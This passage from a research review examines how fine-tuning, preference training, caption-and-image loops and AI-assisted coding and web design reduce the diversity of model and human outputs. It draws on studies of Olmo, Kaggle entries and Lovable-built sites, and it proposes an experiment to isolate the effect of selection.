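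No human raters took part in this DPO stage. According to the *Olmo 3* (2025) report, in many pairs the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. GPT models judged other pairs. So preference training can narrow a model without any new human choices. Older human choices may still have had an influence, because some of Instruct's examples came from models such as GPT-4, which had learned from human feedback.

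Other studies attribute the main loss to preference training. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had two earlier OLMo models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts and found that DPO reduced variety the most. The breadth of the fine-tuning data could explain why the two results differ. Two teachers tend to answer alike, so a model that imitates them loses variety early, leaving less for DPO to remove than in a model that learns from many sources. But Karouzos and colleagues did not vary breadth alone, since Instruct's data also left out written reasoning and included examples of calling software functions.

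Which training stage narrows outputs most also depends on the model's size and the measure used. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, it fell by 42.3% in fine-tuning and 20.5% in DPO. With 13 billion parameters, it fell by less in fine-tuning (14.9%) than in DPO (25.6%). Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 at 7 billion parameters, and the same kind of model seems to lose most in DPO by their measure but in fine-tuning by the branching factor.

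*The Alignment Tax* (2026) calls DPO the primary driver of narrowing in a test of Mistral 7B, but fine-tuning reduced the number of distinct groups of answers about as much. Ten answers to a question formed 9.28 groups on average before training, 8.63 after fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO. DPO did more to increase the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group, from 1.5% to 4.0%. This DPO stage used UltraFeedback, so GPT-4 was again the rater.

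### How much of the loss matters

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop across all answers with the drop among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On maths, 57–64% remained, and on one of two programming tests, less than 10% did. Stories can't be checked for correctness in this way. Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety in meaning, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety in stories, but the judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time, probably because none of its rewards concerned storytelling.

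Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss on their own, but they base this on only one such change: Think's answers stayed just as similar when its written reasoning was suppressed. Peeperkorn and colleagues let the base model's probabilities guide the trained model as it wrote, which usually increased variety without lowering quality. They also found that wrapping a request in the usual chat format tended to make the answers more alike, even though the model was unchanged.

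Particular clichés can also come from the training data. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) describe work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced the recurring pairing of the name Elias with a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested 20 models themselves and found that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning the most common names mostly made other names common instead.

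### Fine-tuned models can vary too much

Fine-tuning does not always make a model too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the collision ratio:

chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

The model is less varied than people if the ratio is above 1 and more varied if it is below 1. Suppose 80% of programmers solve a problem with a loop and 20% with recursion. Two of their solutions match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If a model splits its answers 60–40, two of them match 52% of the time, so its ratio is 0.52 / 0.68 = 0.76. A model that uses a loop 95% of the time has a ratio of 1.33.

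The researchers fine-tuned four small language models on people's answers to three large surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. Before this training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys. For programs, which the researchers compared by structure rather than exact match, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The ratios moved towards 1 from both directions as the number of human examples increased. A model trained on too few examples can end up too uniform or too varied, depending partly on its starting ratio.

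This fits the results for Olmo 3, and it suggests that fine-tuning on answers from many people should make a narrow model more varied.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two matching probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the difference can't exceed 10 percentage points. This limit is useful for a one-word survey answer but not for an essay, because the divergence adds up over the text. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the limit then allows any difference.

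*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that training models on texts written by human teachers generally did little to make the models' teaching more varied. Feedback on essays was an exception, but there the model asked questions in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments it had learned from, and its vocabulary became more repetitive.

### Pictures and captions in a loop

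Outputs can also narrow without any training. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images:

1. Stable Diffusion XL draws a picture from a text.
2. LLaVA describes the picture in 50 words or fewer.
3. The description becomes the text for the next picture.

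The researchers started from 100 very different texts and ran each at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs of 100 steps. Neither model was trained during the runs, and no person selected any outputs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action. Its pictures then showed people reading in a library, and finally a luxurious red room.

The researchers sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, with motifs such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. They call the result "visual elevator music". The same motifs appeared at higher temperatures, although the descriptions changed more from step to step. The loops also ended in clusters of similar images when the researchers combined four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in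 how much the text changed at each step, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%.

The figure of 12 motifs is approximate because it comes from a rule of thumb for deciding when extra groups stop being useful. The same rule gave about 15 to 20 groups when the researchers analysed most temperatures separately. Some groups are also broad, such as domestic scenes and food. The set-up may also have encouraged the drift, since fifty words leave out many details and the researchers asked LLaVA for "vivid, artistic terms", which may favour dramatic scenery.

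Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, points out that people also lose details when they caption images. Elgammal takes the experiment as evidence that homogenisation starts before any retraining, which is true of this loop. But the article's claim that cultural stagnation is already happening needs other evidence, since people rarely pass an image through 100 captions.

In a similar loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), each picture generally resembled the previous one closely from the second step onwards. The runs generally settled quickly, but they could still have settled on different pictures.

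Repeated AI processing does not always reduce measured variety. In Li and colleagues' writing chains, the diversity of the all-AI stories rose by 0.024 between the first draft and the last, while that of the all-human stories fell by 0.11. But the AI stories were far more alike to begin with, and the changes were mostly rewording. Two separate AI chains both feature a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

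### What a person in the loop could change

None of these studies put a person into the picture-and-caption loop. Hintze and colleagues suggest that continuous human curation might keep its output varied, but they did not test this.

Human selection could help preserve details that would otherwise be lost. Suppose a picture includes a newspaper, LLaVA mentions it in 95% of descriptions, and a new picture based on such a description shows it 80% of the time. The newspaper then has a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.8) of surviving one step and a 6% chance of surviving ten. Now suppose the generator draws four pictures at each step and a person picks one with a newspaper whenever possible. If the four pictures are independent, the chance of surviving ten steps rises to 59%. Most of the remaining loss happens in the descriptions. If the person could also choose among four descriptions, the chance would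 be 98%.

This only works if the person wants to keep the newspaper. Someone who always picks the most beautiful picture might reach the red room sooner.

Experiments with related systems suggest that human selection can help an image generator produce difficult images but can also reduce variety. *Evolutionary Retrofitting* (2024) describes a generator that adjusts to users' clicks without retraining. Selection helped it produce difficult combinations, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun fighting tentacles in a jungle. But after users clicked on pictures with red hair, most pictures in the next batch had red hair. *FABRIC* (2023), which also uses feedback on earlier images to guide later ones, reports that variety often collapsed after a few rounds.

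### Similar code, different strategies

People can change or reject what an AI model offers, so similar AI outputs don't have to lead to similar finished work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) tested this with 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. It compared the programs' literal code, such as variable names, and also their embeddings, which place programs close together if they take the same approach, even when the names differ.

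The clearest convergence was in the choice of "seed", a number that programs often set to make their random steps repeatable. Hardly anyone thinks about this choice, and programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. The share of seeded programs that used 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and, according to the regression, by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. It reached 91.9% in May 2026.

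The code in general also became more alike. The average distance between the literal code of two entries in the same contest started at 0.78 and fell by 0.0017 a month, or about 0.07 over three and a half years. Burtch found no significant change in the distance between approaches, but the range of uncertainty includes a monthly fall as large as the one for literal code. Contests with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this link was about half as strong as the one for literal code. A second measure, which estimates how many independent ways the entries differ, supports Burtch's conclusion more firmly because it fell for literal code but not for approach.

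Burtch suggests that people keep control of the choices they specify and leave the rest to the AI. A Kaggle contestant may ask for a particular kind of model without saying how to name variables or load data. The results fit this explanation. Naming, data loading and plotting converged, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. Kaggle also rewards people for finding a better strategy than their rivals. When nobody cares how a task gets done, people may leave the strategy to the AI as well.

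### Websites built from defaults

Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied a task in which people left much more to the AI. Seventy-three graduate students each built a website for a different real business with Lovable, a tool that turns written requests into working websites. Their grades depended partly on originality, but one analysis placed 64 of the 73 sites (88%) in six visual groups. Other reasonable settings for the analysis gave between three and twelve groups.

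Lovable returned one finished design per request, so students could accept it or ask for changes but could not choose among alternatives. Whatever they didn't specify came from the model's habits and the tool's templates, components and themes. In nine recorded sessions, the students voiced 440 judgments of what they saw, and only 3.4% mentioned originality. In a survey, students who felt more in control had not built more unusual sites.

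This is good evidence that the sites had a lot in common, but weaker evidence that Lovable was the cause. The study had no comparison group using another tool or none, and all the students had attended the same three-hour lecture on how to build such sites. Boussioux and colleagues also cite earlier research that found websites becoming more alike after 2007, long before generative AI, and linked this partly to shared software libraries. Finally, the study's data can't separate the model's effect from that of the templates built into the tool.

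### When only some people use AI

The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people use the tool. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the diversity of everyone's work when a share x of people use AI:

(1 − x)² × diversity without AI + x² × diversity with AI + 2x(1 − x) × average distance between the two groups' work

Suppose diversity is 0.6 among people who don't use AI and 0.2 among those who do, and the average distance between the two groups' work is 0.7. Overall diversity is 0.62 if 20% of people use AI, 0.55 if half do and 0.20 if everyone does. A few AI users can increase overall diversity because their work differs from everyone else's, even though they produce work much more like one another's. A study done early in a tool's spread could therefore miss later narrowing.

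With one AI model, diversity was higher when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text than when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote it. The researchers produced these curves by mixing texts they had collected separately, so the curves do not show what happens when people see and react to one another's work.

### An experiment that would isolate selection

To separate selection from these other causes, researchers could generate one set of candidates with one model and apply different selection rules to it. They would then train a copy of the model on each rule's picks, with the same number of examples and the same settings:

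| Who or what picks | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no further training) | The starting level of variety |
| Chance | The effect of retraining alone |
| Each rater separately | The effect of human taste |
| A majority of raters | The effect of combining their choices |
| An AI judge | The effect of replacing people |

Finally, they would sample many new answers from each copy and compare how varied the answers are at similar quality. Repeating the experiment with more varied candidates would show whether that variety makes the selection rule matter more.

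*StyleDrop* (2023) comes close to this design. Its developers taught an image generator a visual style, produced 64 images for each of 30 prompts, and retrained the model on images picked at random, by a person or by CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. The match between images and prompts rose from 0.303 to 0.322 with random picks, 0.328 with human picks and 0.339 with CLIP's picks. Random picks produced about three quarters of the gain from human picks, which shows why a random control is important. The developers measured how well images matched the prompt and the style, but not how varied they were. The person also picked only ten images, while CLIP picked one per prompt.

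Other studies each used part of this design. Falahati and colleagues changed the curators and measured variety, but their curators were programs. Earle and colleagues compared an AI agent's choices with random ones in their version of Picbreeder, but did not retrain a model on the results. Zhang and colleagues kept the chooser fixed and varied the candidates. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups of people, but generated every answer at a temperature of zero. If those models still exist, sampling them repeatedly at a higher temperature would show whether the choice of raters affected the variety of their answers.
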